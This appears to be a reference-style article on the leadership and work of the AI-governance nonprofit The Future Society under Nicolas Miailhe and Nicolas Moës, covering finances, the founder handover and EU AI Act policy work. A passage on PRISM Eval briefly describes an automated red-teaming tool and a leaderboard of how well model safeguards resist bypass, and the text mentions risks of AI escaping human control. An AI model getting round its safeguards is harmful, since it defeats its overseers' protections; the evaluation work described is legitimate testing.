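# Leadership of The Future Society: from Nicolas Miailhe to Nicolas Moës

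## How Nicolas Miailhe founded and led The Future Society, 2014 to 2023

The Future Society (TFS) is a nonprofit that works on the laws, technical standards and institutions used to govern artificial intelligence. In the United States and Europe, it does policy research, advises governments and brings officials together with scientists and companies. TFS has had two leaders. Nicolas Miailhe co-founded it in 2014 and ran it as president until December 2023, and Nicolas Moës became executive director in 2024. The World Economic Forum describes Moës as an economist by training who had earlier worked on the drafting of the EU AI Act.

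### From student club to nonprofit

Miailhe started TFS in autumn 2014 with Simon Mueller, Hugo Zylberberg and Ionuts Lacusta, as a student club at the Kennedy School, Harvard's school of public policy. One of the founders later explained in Diplomatic Courier's *The Future Is Cognitive* that they started it because they believed industry, cities and nations were going through a radical transformation, and that governments, companies, scientists and civil society needed to talk to each other about it. AI was only one part of this broad programme.

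Miailhe's earlier career explains some of the breadth. Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, where he held a visiting fellowship, lists ten years of work in emerging markets such as India and a post as regional director for South Asia at Safran Sagem, an aerospace and defence company. It also lists two earlier ventures that look like precursors to TFS. Sisyphos, which Miailhe started in 2009, was a nonprofit network between India and Europe focused on the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. People for Global Transformation, which he co-convened in 2012, gathered fifteen leaders to advise cities on urban development. It already used the label "think-and-do tank", which TFS later used for itself.

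In 2015 Miailhe co-founded the AI Initiative as a programme within TFS, according to the World Bank's profile of him. Cyrus Hodes directed the programme, which drew on Harvard students, faculty and alumni as well as people from industry. Its stated mission was to help shape a global policy framework for AI. From then on, AI gradually became TFS's main focus.

The club seems to have become a separate legal body in 2016, the year of formation given by Cause IQ, a company that compiles data on American nonprofits. The earliest tax filing in ProPublica's *Future Society Inc* covers 2016 and shows $20,100 in contributions and no spending, which is consistent with an organisation in its first months. The separation could still have happened earlier, because very small nonprofits need not file a full return and so can exist for a while without appearing in the database. TFS remained associated with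 Harvard after the legal separation. In February 2018 it still gave the Kennedy School as its base, and only later biographies describe Miailhe as the founder of an independent organisation that he had "incubated" there.

### A method built on access

TFS had an income of under $54,000 in 2017, so it could not afford a large research staff. Miailhe instead brought officials, executives and academics together, in person or online, drew recommendations from their discussions and presented them to governments. He also advised governments and multinational companies directly, and taught at Sciences Po in Paris, at IE in Madrid and at the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai.

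Miailhe also worked through seats on expert bodies. He belonged to the expert group that developed the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, and then to the group's successor. By 2022, according to the OECD's profile of him, he also represented civil society on the steering committee of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body with expert working groups, and co-led its committee on climate action and biodiversity. According to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, he was also a member of UNESCO's high-level expert group on AI ethics and had a role as an AI expert at the World Bank. He also sat on three committees of an ethics initiative at the IEEE, the engineers' professional association.

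These appointments are good evidence that governments and international bodies wanted Miailhe to take part, but much weaker evidence of his influence. A group produced the OECD principles, and a list of its members does not show who contributed what.

### The Global Civic Debate

TFS tried this kind of convening with the public in the Global Civic Debate. It ran the debate for seven months through 21 events and an online forum in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Russian, and published the results in September 2018. TFS's *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports 2,200 participants, 702 of whom wrote something, and a total of 1,291 written proposals and 2,074 votes. The 17 partners included the French data protection authority CNIL, the research institute of the Chinese company Tencent, and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit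 concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

Later in 2018, TFS proposed a workshop to the Internet Governance Forum, *Maturing efficient processes for global governance of AI* (2018), in which it credited participants with more than 3,300 policy proposals. This is over twice the 1,291 proposals in its own report. Someone probably added the 2,074 votes, which would bring the total to 3,365. The report also uses the figure of more than 3,300 in one place, but for "contributions".

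TFS drew seven insights from the material. It judged the prevailing notion of AI obsolete and offered a working definition of AI as, roughly, large social and technical systems that run machine-learning algorithms on big data with supercomputers. It found no shared moral norms on which a universal view of AI could rest, but thought that the wish for trustworthy AI was universal. The 2,200 participants are weak evidence for that second claim, since they had chosen to join a forum about AI. Another insight was that blockchain, the technology of shared digital ledgers, might help secure data, though TFS conceded that most such uses were unexplored.

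The recommendations were more concrete. TFS called for:

- an intergovernmental panel of scientists to establish the facts about AI for policymakers;
- an "AI4SDGs Center" that would apply AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals;
- a regulated global exchange for data;
- a study of whether autonomous weapons and some other matters needed treaties;
- a financial model for rebuilding social safety nets if AI cost many people their jobs;
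- a move from "United States versus China" to "United States with China".

TFS invited members of the European AI Alliance, a forum on AI policy, to a launch at the European Parliament on 26 September, with Miailhe and the Dutch member Marietje Schaake as speakers. Two weeks later, Hannah Bergstrom reviewed the seven insights approvingly in Diplomatic Courier's *The Future of AI Governance* and questioned none of them. The magazine also published Miailhe's account of why TFS began, so it had some connection to TFS.

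### Two meetings in Dubai

The other large project of 2018 was invitation-only and government-backed, unlike the civic debate, which anyone could join. On 10 February, Omar bin Sultan Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for AI, hosted a day of closed discussions during the World Government Summit, an annual gathering in Dubai. TFS called the event both the Global AI Governance Forum and the Global Governance of AI Roundtable. The aim was to produce a roadmap that countries around the world could adopt.

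Accounts of the day differ on how many people attended and who led it. TFS reported almost 100 participants from over 20 countries in its press release *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018), and said its AI Initiative had been "invited to contribute". According to the later workshop proposal, there were over 100 participants and TFS had "led the organisation" on a commission from the minister. A reporter for the technology site Futurism, the only journalist with access, counted over 50 experts and named the AI Initiative and the minister as joint organisers.

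According to Futurism, the guests included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the investor Jaan Tallinn, staff from OpenAI, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon, and officials from France, Canada, Russia and Singapore. Al Olama told them that the day would change history.

There was more disagreement in the discussion. When one panellist suggested that ethics is the same everywhere, others replied that countries disagree about privacy, the rights of women and minorities, and even how to value human life. Someone proposed regional codes of ethics as a first step. When the group discussed who should lead international cooperation, one participant objected that it should not speak for the world when it was "mostly all western", with one person from Japan. Another thought it was too early for a single global hub. In a separate session, which Futurism also covered, a panellist urged every government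 to appoint a minister for AI, as the Emirates had done, and colleagues wondered whether a minister of DNA would come next. The day ended with few clear answers, though there was some agreement that bans tend to push research elsewhere and that governments should therefore fund beneficial research and keep pace with companies.

TFS then delivered a report and action plan to the minister for creating what it called a "revolving global platform" for AI governance. The immediate result was a second, larger meeting in February 2019. The World Government Summit's *Governance of A.I. Roundtable* says that 250 people attended and that the aim was a governance framework with "international legitimacy". Marek Havrda, policy director at the AI company GoodAI, chaired one of the subcommittees and described the work in *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019*. Fourteen expert groups covered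 subjects from explainable AI to the adoption of AI in developing countries. The ideas raised included a "CERN for AI", in which the best researchers would build advanced systems together under high security, and a tax on companies based on how much of their users' attention they take.

Daniel Faggella (2019), who runs the market research firm Emerj, thought TFS had done an excellent job of organising the second meeting. He also found people in policy better informed than a year or two before. But he expected the groups involved to start fighting once their recommendations began to influence regulation.

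The meetings clearly succeeded as gatherings, but it is harder to credit them with advancing common rules, since none of these accounts reports a government adopting a rule or plan because of them. TFS had also grown close to its host. The 2018 workshop proposal lists Hodes, the director of the AI Initiative, as a government speaker from the Asia-Pacific region, on a panel that TFS advertised as including the Emirates. This did not necessarily compromise anything, but it matters when reading TFS's own description of the event.

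### Digital empires and a panel of scientists

Miailhe's published work helps explain why he put so much effort into such meetings. In an early article on the domestic effects of automation, *Will we Succeed in Making the AI Revolution Work for Everyone?* (2017), he argued that countries might have to reinvent social security, redistribution and education so that people could change occupation repeatedly. He also argued that regulation should protect the most vulnerable from exclusion and from discrimination by algorithms.

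In *The Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miailhe argued that AI could well concentrate economic power, although many people expected digital technology to spread it. Large companies benefit from economies of scale, he argued, and AI accelerates the concentration. States financed the underlying science, and they support or control these companies to varying degrees. He called such a partnership between states and companies a "digital empire" because it could share the features of historical empires: power over a wide territory, inequality between the centre and the regions it administers, and a political project advanced through economic, institutional and ideological influence. He thought the United States and China would probably dominate. Europe would have to invest far more or settle for alliances that amounted to "cyber-vassalization", and Africa faced "cyber-colonization".

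Not everyone accepts this view. Colomina Saló and Galceran Vercher (2024), writing for the Barcelona think tank CIDOB, accept that the United States and China lead the race, but argue that AI development is far more varied than the great powers' rhetoric implies and that observers underrate emerging actors in the Global South. The French article *L'intelligence artificielle, une géopolitique des fantasmes* goes further and treats the international competition itself as resting on a fantasy, fed by national myths, of what the technology can do. Both address a whole genre that includes Miailhe's essay. The first argument seems strongest against his picture of Africa as a battleground for other people's empires. However, TFS later advised several African governments on their national AI strategies, which seems hard to reconcile with thinking them powerless.

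In *AI & Global Governance* (2018), an essay for the United Nations University, Miailhe argued that if two empires are racing, each has a reason to cut corners on safety and ethics. He added that populations differ in how much risk they will accept, citing a survey in which people in Nigeria, Turkey and South Africa were about twice as willing as people in Britain, Germany and Belgium to let a robot perform major surgery on them. He proposed combining soft instruments, such as industry standards and codes of conduct, which adapt quickly, with binding law, which sets the same minimum for everyone. He wanted both to rest on an agreed base of facts, and looked to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments, as a model.

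He acknowledged that the IPCC model had weaknesses. Critics had faulted the IPCC for being imprecise about how certain its findings were, and for being insensitive to political and cultural context when it summarised research. Much of the useful literature on AI also appears outside scientific journals, mixed in with fear-mongering, so an AI panel would have the further difficulty of separating the two.

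### What others took up

Of TFS's proposals, the panel had the most visible follow-up, but Miailhe credited the idea to the French president, Emmanuel Macron, who had proposed such a panel in March 2018, six months before the civic debate report came out. TFS described its own part as "support". Canada and France announced plans for the panel in December 2018, and the project developed into the Global Partnership on AI. Miailhe later sat on its steering committee.

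The United Nations launched its own scientific panel in September 2025 to assess the risks and opportunities of AI, as Devex's *UN launches two institutions to govern artificial intelligence* reported. The panel is close in purpose to what Miailhe had asked for, but AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) traces it through a General Assembly resolution of August 2025 and the Global Digital Compact to a 2024 recommendation by the UN's own advisory body on AI. The evidence supports only the claim that TFS was an early and persistent advocate of an idea that several governments also held.

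Few independent sources have assessed TFS under Miailhe. A University of Pennsylvania index listed it among the best AI think tanks of 2019, according to *The Future Society*, a page on the consultancy EY's website. The sharpest criticism came from the participants in Dubai, and was more about who attended the meeting than how TFS had run it. InfluenceWatch compiled a longer profile in October 2023, two months before Miailhe stepped down, but it is descriptive and takes most of its information about the programmes from TFS's own website and annual report. By then TFS's work had moved some way from open debates about the future of AI towards AI in the courts, EU legislation and the Athens Roundtable, a yearly meeting on AI and the rule of law that TFS had co-founded in 2019.

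## The change of director in 2024 and Miailhe's move to PRISM Eval

Miailhe stepped down as chief executive in December 2023, a little over nine years after he co-founded TFS. The month comes from his own biographies, including the one on the Foresight Institute's website. After a search, the board chose Moës, then TFS's director of EU AI governance, to succeed him. TFS announced the appointment on 27 March 2024 but dated it only to "earlier this year", so Moës may have taken over in January or February. Longterm Wiki (2026), an online reference work that uses a language model to check its entries, gives March as the start of his term, but that date seems to come from the announcement.

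It is unclear who ran TFS in the interval. The 2024 tax return, as ProPublica reproduces it, lists Moës as executive director and Miailhe as president and co-founder, without dates for either, and names no interim head. TFS paid Miailhe $150,000 in 2023 and $19,000 in 2024, which is between six and seven weeks' pay at the 2023 rate. He may therefore have stayed on salary into February to hand over, though the money could also have been a fee for later work. A fuller copy of the return, in Civic Intelligence's *The Future Society Inc*, lists him as working 40 hours a week. That would fit a short full-time handover, but it seems unlikely as an average for the year in which he started a company.

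TFS said that Miailhe "transitions to his new role on the Board", in an announcement quoted by Longterm Wiki. That phrase doesn't explain why he left. He most likely wanted to build PRISM Eval, which dates from 2024, but this is inferred from the timing.

The accounts show no sign that financial trouble forced the change. Revenue rose from about $755,000 in 2021 to $2.09 million in 2022 and $2.17 million in 2023. TFS owed more than it owned at the end of 2019, but by the end of 2023 it had net assets of $2.15 million, enough to cover more than 21 months of spending at the 2023 rate. Its main source of revenue also changed from paid services, which brought in two-thirds of the total in 2019, to contributions, which made up 97% in 2023. Moës therefore took over an organisation that depended almost entirely on donors, most of whom had presumably come to know it under Miailhe.

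The returns for 2023 and 2024 list the same four unpaid directors: Simon Mueller, a co-founder and the treasurer, De Kai, Eva-Marie Müller-Stuler and Julien Merceron. A fifth director, Sarah Pearce, left in October 2023, two months before Miailhe stepped down. The board promoted Moës, one of TFS's three programme directors, to replace him. Moës had earned $99,407 in 2023, less than either of the other two, and earned $163,600 in 2024, somewhat more than Miailhe had.

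### From president to chair to adviser

Miailhe left TFS in stages. A July 2024 copy of his TFS profile listed him as founder and chair of the board, and also as chief executive of PRISM Eval. By April 2026 TFS's website listed him as an adviser and former chair, so he gave up the chair between those dates. The Org, a website that publishes organisation charts, still listed him as non-executive chairman in a copy from November 2025, but such pages easily go out of date, so this does little to narrow the period.

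For at least some months, Moës answered to a board chaired by Miailhe, his predecessor. The chair was not a day-to-day post, but a nonprofit's board appoints its executive director, reviews the director's pay and can dismiss the director.

Moës was also on the board. According to *Nick Moës*, a profile published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he is secretary of the board as well as executive director. The 2024 return, as copied by Civic Intelligence, lists six voting members, four of them independent. This would fit a board of the four unpaid directors plus Miailhe and Moës, whom TFS paid. If so, the independent members could have outvoted both leaders.

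### How the handover compares with others

Nonprofits are often advised that a departing founder should make a clean break. Tuomala, Yeh and Milway (2018) tested this advice in *Making Founder Successions Work*, written for Bridgespan, a consultancy for nonprofits. They drew a random sample of 2,000 from 20,563 organisations with revenue above $3 million, and found 106 in which a founder had handed over between 2009 and 2015. They also ran a survey covering 202 founder successions and interviewed 49 people at 31 organisations.

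In the survey, 31% of founders had made an amicable clean break and 45% had stayed on in some role, as staff, board members or advisers. The other 24% had left involuntarily. The authors then compared one combination, a founder who stays and a successor from inside the organisation, with every other kind of succession:

| Share of organisations | Founder stayed, successor from inside | All other successions |
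|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew faster than in a control group | 47% | 39% |
| Successor lasted more than three years | 73% | 65% |
| Organisation called the transition a success | 88% | 69% |

TFS followed the combination that did best. Its timing was also typical, since founders in the study were most likely to leave around the ten-year mark or after 25 years.

This advantage is less certain than it looks, however. The first two rows appear to rest on the 106 cases in the tax sample. Even if those cases were split evenly between the two groups, a gap of eight percentage points would be smaller than one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. The gap in the third row is larger, but it is based on people's judgments of their own organisations. The comparison group also includes founders whose boards forced them out, and these successions were the least likely to succeed. A fairer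 test of the usual advice would compare founders who stayed with those who left amicably. Finally, founders probably stay more often when they already get on with their successor, so a good relationship might explain both why they stayed and why the succession succeeded.

On the study's measures, TFS has done well so far. Revenue rose 57% in 2024, to $3.41 million, and contributions rose by about as much, so donors did not leave with Miailhe, although some of that money may have come from grants agreed before the handover. Civic Intelligence ranks TFS's revenue growth from 2021 to 2024 above that of 88% of similar nonprofits, but Miailhe led TFS for two of those three years, including the one in which revenue nearly tripled. Moës will not reach the three-year mark until early 2027.

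The study is more useful on what role a founder who stays should take. Tuomala and colleagues asked whether founders had made a positive difference in particular tasks. When the founder sat on the board, 58% of respondents said the founder had helped by mentoring the new director, compared with 75% when the founder was an adviser or consultant. Advisers were also rated positively more often for fundraising (96% to 82%) and for every other task except setting strategy, where board members led by 74% to 67%. Each figure covers only part of the survey, so small differences mean little. Still, the pattern suggests that Miailhe took a more useful role when he eventually moved from chair to adviser.

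One case in the study closely resembles Miailhe's. Wendy Kopp founded Teach For America, left to run the international organisation Teach For All, and became chair of Teach For America's board. She had hoped to mentor her successors, but the post made her their boss. She risked looking like an overbearing founder whenever she asserted herself, but the organisation lacked the strong chair it needed when she held back. "I shouldn't have been the board chair," she told the researchers. Miailhe also ran a new organisation while chairing the old one, but whether he and Moës had the same difficulty would depend on how they worked together.

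Right To Play, a children's charity in Toronto, handled the problem with a written agreement. Its founder, Johann Koss, kept the relationships with funders and partners and joined in strategic planning as a board member, while his successor, Kevin Frey, managed the staff. If the two disagreed, the matter went first to the board chair, then to a committee and finally to the full board. Koss said that no dispute ever reached the board. But staff found it hard when the two men had adjoining offices, and Koss eventually gave his up. At TFS the founder was himself the chair, so under such a procedure another director would have had to referee any disagreement between him and his successor.

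### PRISM Eval

Miailhe moved from AI policy to AI evaluation as co-founder and chief executive of PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up founded in 2024. Its main business is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses before someone else does. It also works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Miailhe's biographies describe the company as leading a new field called "GenAI Cognitive Science", which seems to be the company's own name for its work.

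PRISM Eval's main product is the Behavior Elicitation Tool, or BET. According to the OECD's *Behavior Elicitation Tool*, an entry in a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, BET is an automated system that tries to draw specified behaviours out of a language model. Customers can use it to look for harmful behaviour or to study other behaviours. It adapts its attempts as it goes, which should make it a harder test than a fixed list of questions that a developer could prepare for. The entry describes the product but does not assess how well it works.

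Better evidence comes from the French armed forces. ActuIA's *PRISM Eval and CEA-List, Winners of the AI Security Challenge* describes a competition that their cyber command and the defence innovation agency ran to find ways to protect AI systems against attack. The other winner, CEA-List, is a French public research institute. More than ten laboratories and companies took part, according to *Sécurisation de l’intelligence artificielle*, the Ministère des Armées' press release on the awards. The jury, which included specialists from the ministry's AI agency and its procurement agency, honoured BET as a way to make large language models more secure, including the kind behind chatbots such as Mistral's Le Chat. Because the judges were technically competent, the prize is some evidence that the tool is useful, but it does not measure how many faults the tool finds or misses.

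PRISM Eval also prepared a public leaderboard for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. It ranked models by robustness, meaning how well their safeguards resist attempts to bypass them. The ranking can help buyers and regulators, who otherwise depend heavily on what developers report about their own models. But it also publicizes a company that sells testing, so a similar ranking by testers with no commercial interest would be more credible.

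Miailhe continued his convening work. He co-founded AI Safety Connect, which the OECD's profile of him describes as a platform for international coordination on the safety of advanced AI. This looks much like his work at TFS, but with a narrower subject. In May 2026 a speakers' agency still described him as PRISM Eval's chief executive and co-lead of AI Safety Connect.

### Overlapping roles

By July 2024 at the latest, Miailhe was both chair of TFS and chief executive of PRISM Eval. The overlap had ended by April 2026, and possibly well before.

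TFS had worked for years on the EU AI Act, which requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, a service PRISM Eval offers. TFS reported in its 2024 return that it had lobbied that year. Both organisations contributed to the Paris summit. TFS co-led the official public consultation beforehand, and its report on the consultation called for attention to AI safety and security, among other subjects.

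TFS had a conflict-of-interest policy. According to the return, each director, officer and employee signs a yearly form acknowledging the policy and disclosing financial interests and family relationships that could create a conflict. The president sends out and collects the forms, but the return lists Miailhe as president and Moës as principal officer, so it is unclear which of them did this in 2024. TFS answered "no" to the return's questions about business relationships with its own insiders, their relatives, or entities in which such people hold more than 35%. These answers cover dealings with TFS, but not whether a policy TFS supported could benefit a director's company, which is the kind of interest the yearly forms are meant to identify.

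The OECD's profile of Miailhe lists him as co-founder and chief executive of PRISM Eval and as a member of expert groups on AI risk and accountability, AI incidents and computing power. It classes him as a member of civil society, the category he belonged to when he ran TFS.

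## The Future Society under Nicolas Moës

Moës had spent about five years in senior posts at TFS when the board promoted him. He took a master's degree in economics at Oxford and then worked on EU technology strategy, automation and trade at Bruegel, a Brussels economic policy think tank. According to the World Economic Forum, his thesis dealt with how to design institutions that resolve global tragedies of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each person's restraint mostly benefits others. AI policy poses a similar problem if, as Miailhe argued in 2018, countries in a race each have a reason to cut corners on safety.

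Moës was head of operations at TFS and then its director of European AI governance. He also represented Belgium on two committees that write AI standards, one at the International Organization for Standardization and one run by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The European committee matters because the EU AI Act leaves much technical detail to standards, and a company that follows the official ones can presume it complies with the matching parts of the law. According to the Foresight Institute's profile of Moës, he left both committees in 2024, the year he took over TFS. The IAPP and the World Economic Forum still list him as a member of both, but those listings are probably out of date.

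Moës's other appointments are narrower and more technical than Miailhe's were at TFS. They include OECD expert groups on AI incidents, on risk and accountability, and on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He also sits on a forecasting panel on AI and contributes to a risk index at MIT.

Moës still appears to be executive director. The Foresight Institute and the World Economic Forum both give him that title, the Forum on a page marked 2026, but neither profile is precise enough to confirm that he holds the post as of December 2026.

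### Rules for general-purpose AI models

In early 2020 Moës appeared on a Future of Life Institute podcast about the long-term importance of current AI policy. His main project over the next few years was the EU AI Act. The European Commission drafted the Act around uses of AI, with heavy duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. General-purpose AI models fit this scheme badly because they have no single use. In autumn 2023 the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating how the Act should treat such models.

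Moës and his colleague Frank Ryan set out an answer in TFS's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023). They separated the models themselves from the generative AI systems that companies build on top of them, and then split the models into two types, with the longest list of duties for the most advanced. The final Act has a similar structure:

| TFS's proposal | Providers in 2023, by TFS's estimate | Nearest equivalent in the Act |
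|---|---|---|
| Generative AI systems | Over 400 | Duties to disclose and label AI-generated content |
| Type-I general-purpose AI models | About 14 | Duties for all general-purpose AI models, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy |
| Type-II (cutting-edge) general-purpose AI models | About 10 | Further duties for models with "systemic risk", including evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity |

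Six providers made models of both types, so TFS was proposing rules for about 18 model developers in all. This was part of its case that the rules would be proportionate, since the hundreds of smaller companies building products would have the fewest duties.

The two types differed in how general their capabilities were, which TFS thought predicted risk "quite well". Generality is hard to measure, so the paper used the amount of computation in training as a substitute. Developers know this figure and can predict it because computing power is one of their main costs. TFS wanted regulators to update the measure until a better one was available. The Act similarly presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but the Commission can change this threshold and can also designate models on other grounds.

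This resemblance does not establish that TFS designed the compromise. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, traces the compromise to proposals from Spain, which then chaired the member states' negotiations, to the Parliament's and the member states' own texts, and to two earlier EU laws on digital services and markets. Negotiators were already discussing tiers as a way to reconcile the two sides. TFS may have helped to argue for the tiers or to decide where to draw the lines between them, but the resemblance would be the same if it had only supported the idea that prevailed.

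The use of computation was controversial. Google (2023), in a paper on the tiered approach written that October, argued that any extra tier should depend on what a model can do, as measured by testing its outputs, and not on computation, user numbers or training data. It wanted voluntary codes to specify which tests to use and what developers should do about the risks. Google had an obvious interest in flexible rules, but the technical objection is a good one. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it. But a developer can test a model's outputs only after building it, whereas it can estimate the computation beforehand and plan for the duties that follow. TFS had in effect conceded the objection by calling its measure provisional. The Act drew on both positions, with a threshold based on computation and a voluntary code for the details.

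*Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the European Journal of Risk Regulation, makes a deeper objection to the category itself, arguing that the rules for general-purpose AI models are inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. The rest of the Act regulates systems by their use, and the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. The TFS paper would answer that some problems, such as misuse and the concentration of power, arise with the model before anyone builds a product on it. This seems right for the most capable models, since a company building a product on one can do little about dangerous abilities the developer left in it. It is less convincing for the lower tier, where the developers' duties are mostly about documentation.

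### The AI Office

*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) presents the Act as a shift from reacting to technology towards anticipating it, but questions whether regulators can enforce it and whether it will last. TFS had worked on enforcement before negotiators reached a deal on the Act, publishing the memo *Giving Agency to the AI Act* in spring 2023 and *A Blueprint for the European AI Office* that October. The blueprint proposed design features for a central body to enforce the law on cross-border problems, with general-purpose AI models as the main example. National regulators would struggle with these models because the same few companies supply every member state.

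The EU centralised enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, making the European Commission solely responsible for it. The Commission acts through an AI Office that can demand information, evaluate models and, from August 2026 under the Act's timetable, have developers fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Commission also created the office quickly, bringing its founding decision into force before the Act itself so that preparations could begin after the political agreement of 8 December 2023.

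The AI Office is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency. This saved time, since a new agency would have needed its own legislation. The drawback is that the officials who decide whether to penalise a large American developer work for an institution that also negotiates trade with the United States and promotes AI investment in Europe. The founding decision also requires the Office to avoid duplicating the work of other EU bodies.

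### The Code of Practice

By the time the Act became law, Moës was running TFS, and Emily Gillett held his old job as director of EU AI governance. Their next task was the Code of Practice, which turns the Act's brief duties for general-purpose AI models into specific steps. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from over 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal commentary site, puts the number above 1,400.

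In spring 2025, TFS published *Closing the Gap*, an analysis of the third draft with five recommendations for strengthening it. techUK's *EU releases final version of AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports complaints that the drafts went beyond the Act and could stifle innovation, and describes the final version as an attempt to address those complaints. techUK is a trade association for technology companies, so its members had reason to welcome such changes. TFS responded to the final Code on 10 July, the day it came out, and published a longer analysis within a week.

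Under the final Code, signatories that develop the most advanced models commit to writing a safety framework, reporting to the AI Office on each model and assessing four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a developer signs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. As with the Act, TFS was one of many participants, and we would need to compare successive drafts with its recommendations to tell whether it changed the text.

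### The Paris consultation

TFS's largest project in Moës's first year was the consultation for the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in February 2025. TFS's *Citizens and Experts Unite* reports that more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts took part. The partners were the French Digital Council, the civic platform Make.org, Sciences Po and the AI & Society Institute. TFS led the expert part, which drew on universities, nonprofits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, instead reports over 11,000 citizens and more than 200 expert organisations. The difference between experts and organisations matters because one organisation may speak for thousands of members.

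This exercise involved about five times as many members of the public as Miailhe's Global Civic Debate of 2018, and a host government was waiting for the results. In both, however, people chose to take part, so they may not represent the wider public.

The report lists five priorities. The first is global governance of AI with a real role for civil society and poorer countries, including international scientific cooperation on AI risks. The others are shared safety standards, education about AI, environmental sustainability, and AI for public purposes such as healthcare. Its more specific proposals include a report card showing whether AI companies have kept their commitments and a leaderboard ranking models by energy efficiency.

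The summit met the priorities unevenly. The leaders' statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, is strongest on the public interest, the environment and digital divides between countries. It announced a platform for public-interest AI and a network to study the effects of AI on work. On safety, it did little more than commend the two previous summits and note the voluntary commitments companies had made there. The summit produced no report card and set no thresholds for oversight. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the statement.

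*France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two almost separate events, with companies and investors looking for business while others discussed the risks of advanced AI at side meetings. Many civil society groups that had welcomed the British safety summit of 2023 were extremely disappointed. The consultation therefore gave TFS a visible official role, but apparently little influence over the issue it cared about most. The statement followed the consultation only on topics that the French government already favoured.

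### The call for red lines

After Paris, TFS moved from gathering opinions towards campaigning. It surveyed 44 civil society organisations, which ranked ten possible ways of governing AI. It then published explainers on AI crises, AI red lines and whistleblower protection. In September 2025 it launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines with the French Center for AI Safety and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, whose founder, Stuart Russell, had been a guest at TFS's first Dubai meeting.

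The call asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, and more than 70 organisations signed it, by TFS's count. Its organisers timed it for the opening of the UN General Assembly, and it received wide coverage. TFS's *Press Room* lists one NBC report under the headline "U.N. General Assembly calls for binding AI safeguards", which wrongly attributes the signatories' call to the Assembly.

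The American government's position was the most immediate obstacle. Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' efforts to assert centralised control over AI. TFS now describes its task as identifying where consensus is possible and mapping diplomatic routes to it, which suggests that an agreement was still not close in 2026. The campaign put red lines on the agenda, but its deadline looks very unlikely to be met.

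Another objection is practical. A ban on a behaviour such as escaping human control means little unless inspectors can tell when a model has broken it, and developers can dispute what a test shows. In December 2025, TFS brought 76 experts together in London for a closed discussion at that year's Athens Roundtable, where they stressed the need for technical thresholds that regulators could enforce and ways to verify compliance. TFS held another workshop on enforceability in February 2026. A later policy brief on AI-enabled weapons in Africa, which a TFS author co-wrote, starts from the premise that rules cannot reliably protect people if nobody can check compliance. These efforts define the problem well, but governments would still have to agree to let someone inspect their companies and armed forces.

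TFS's current list of severe risks includes all four that the Code of Practice singles out, plus autonomous weapons and dangers to children. The Code asks companies to manage such risks, while red lines would set limits that no company or state could cross. The two can work together, since developers' tests under the Code could provide evidence of where to draw the lines.

### Incidents, sovereignty and computing capacity

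Much of TFS's work in 2026 has concerned what should happen when prohibitions fail. *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*, published in May, is part of a programme that advocates common reporting, secure information sharing, early warnings and a coordinated response. TFS has also written about incident response in the United States and emergency preparedness in Canada. Cross-border coordination may be easier to achieve than red lines, because governments can share warnings without first agreeing on what to ban. But a useful incident report may reveal a weakness that others could exploit, so states and companies have reason to withhold the most serious reports.

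In April, TFS also published a report on European sovereignty in frontier AI, followed by work on the EU's planned "AI gigafactories" (very large computing centres) and on European computing capacity overall. Miailhe had warned about European dependence in 2018, but the subject fits less easily with the rest of TFS's current work. Europe might enforce its rules more confidently if it relied less on foreign suppliers, but more computing capacity would also add another competitor to the race that Miailhe feared. The case for building it therefore depends on whether European developers would be more cautious than the others.

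In May 2026 the TFS press page also listed an article in Tech Policy Press, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*. TFS had supported the Act's approval two years earlier, and in 2025 it had published a study of how the Act governs agents. The title suggests that TFS is willing to criticise a law its director had worked on for years.

### Programmes, staff and money

Under Miailhe, TFS worked on a wide range of subjects, including national AI strategies in Africa, responses to the pandemic, modern slavery, banking and the courts. Its 2021 tax return described its aim as advancing the "responsible adoption" of AI and other emerging technologies. TFS's profile on Idealist, a website for nonprofit jobs, now gives its mission as aligning AI "through better governance" and mentions catastrophic risks from powerful AI. TFS's main programmes cover international governance, European governance and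 AI security policy.

This narrowing began under Miailhe. TFS called 2022 a year of "transition and growth", and all three 2023 papers on the EU came out while he was in charge. The change in funding probably helped as well, because an organisation that relies on paid advisory work has to take up its clients' problems, while one that relies on donations can choose a cause its donors share.

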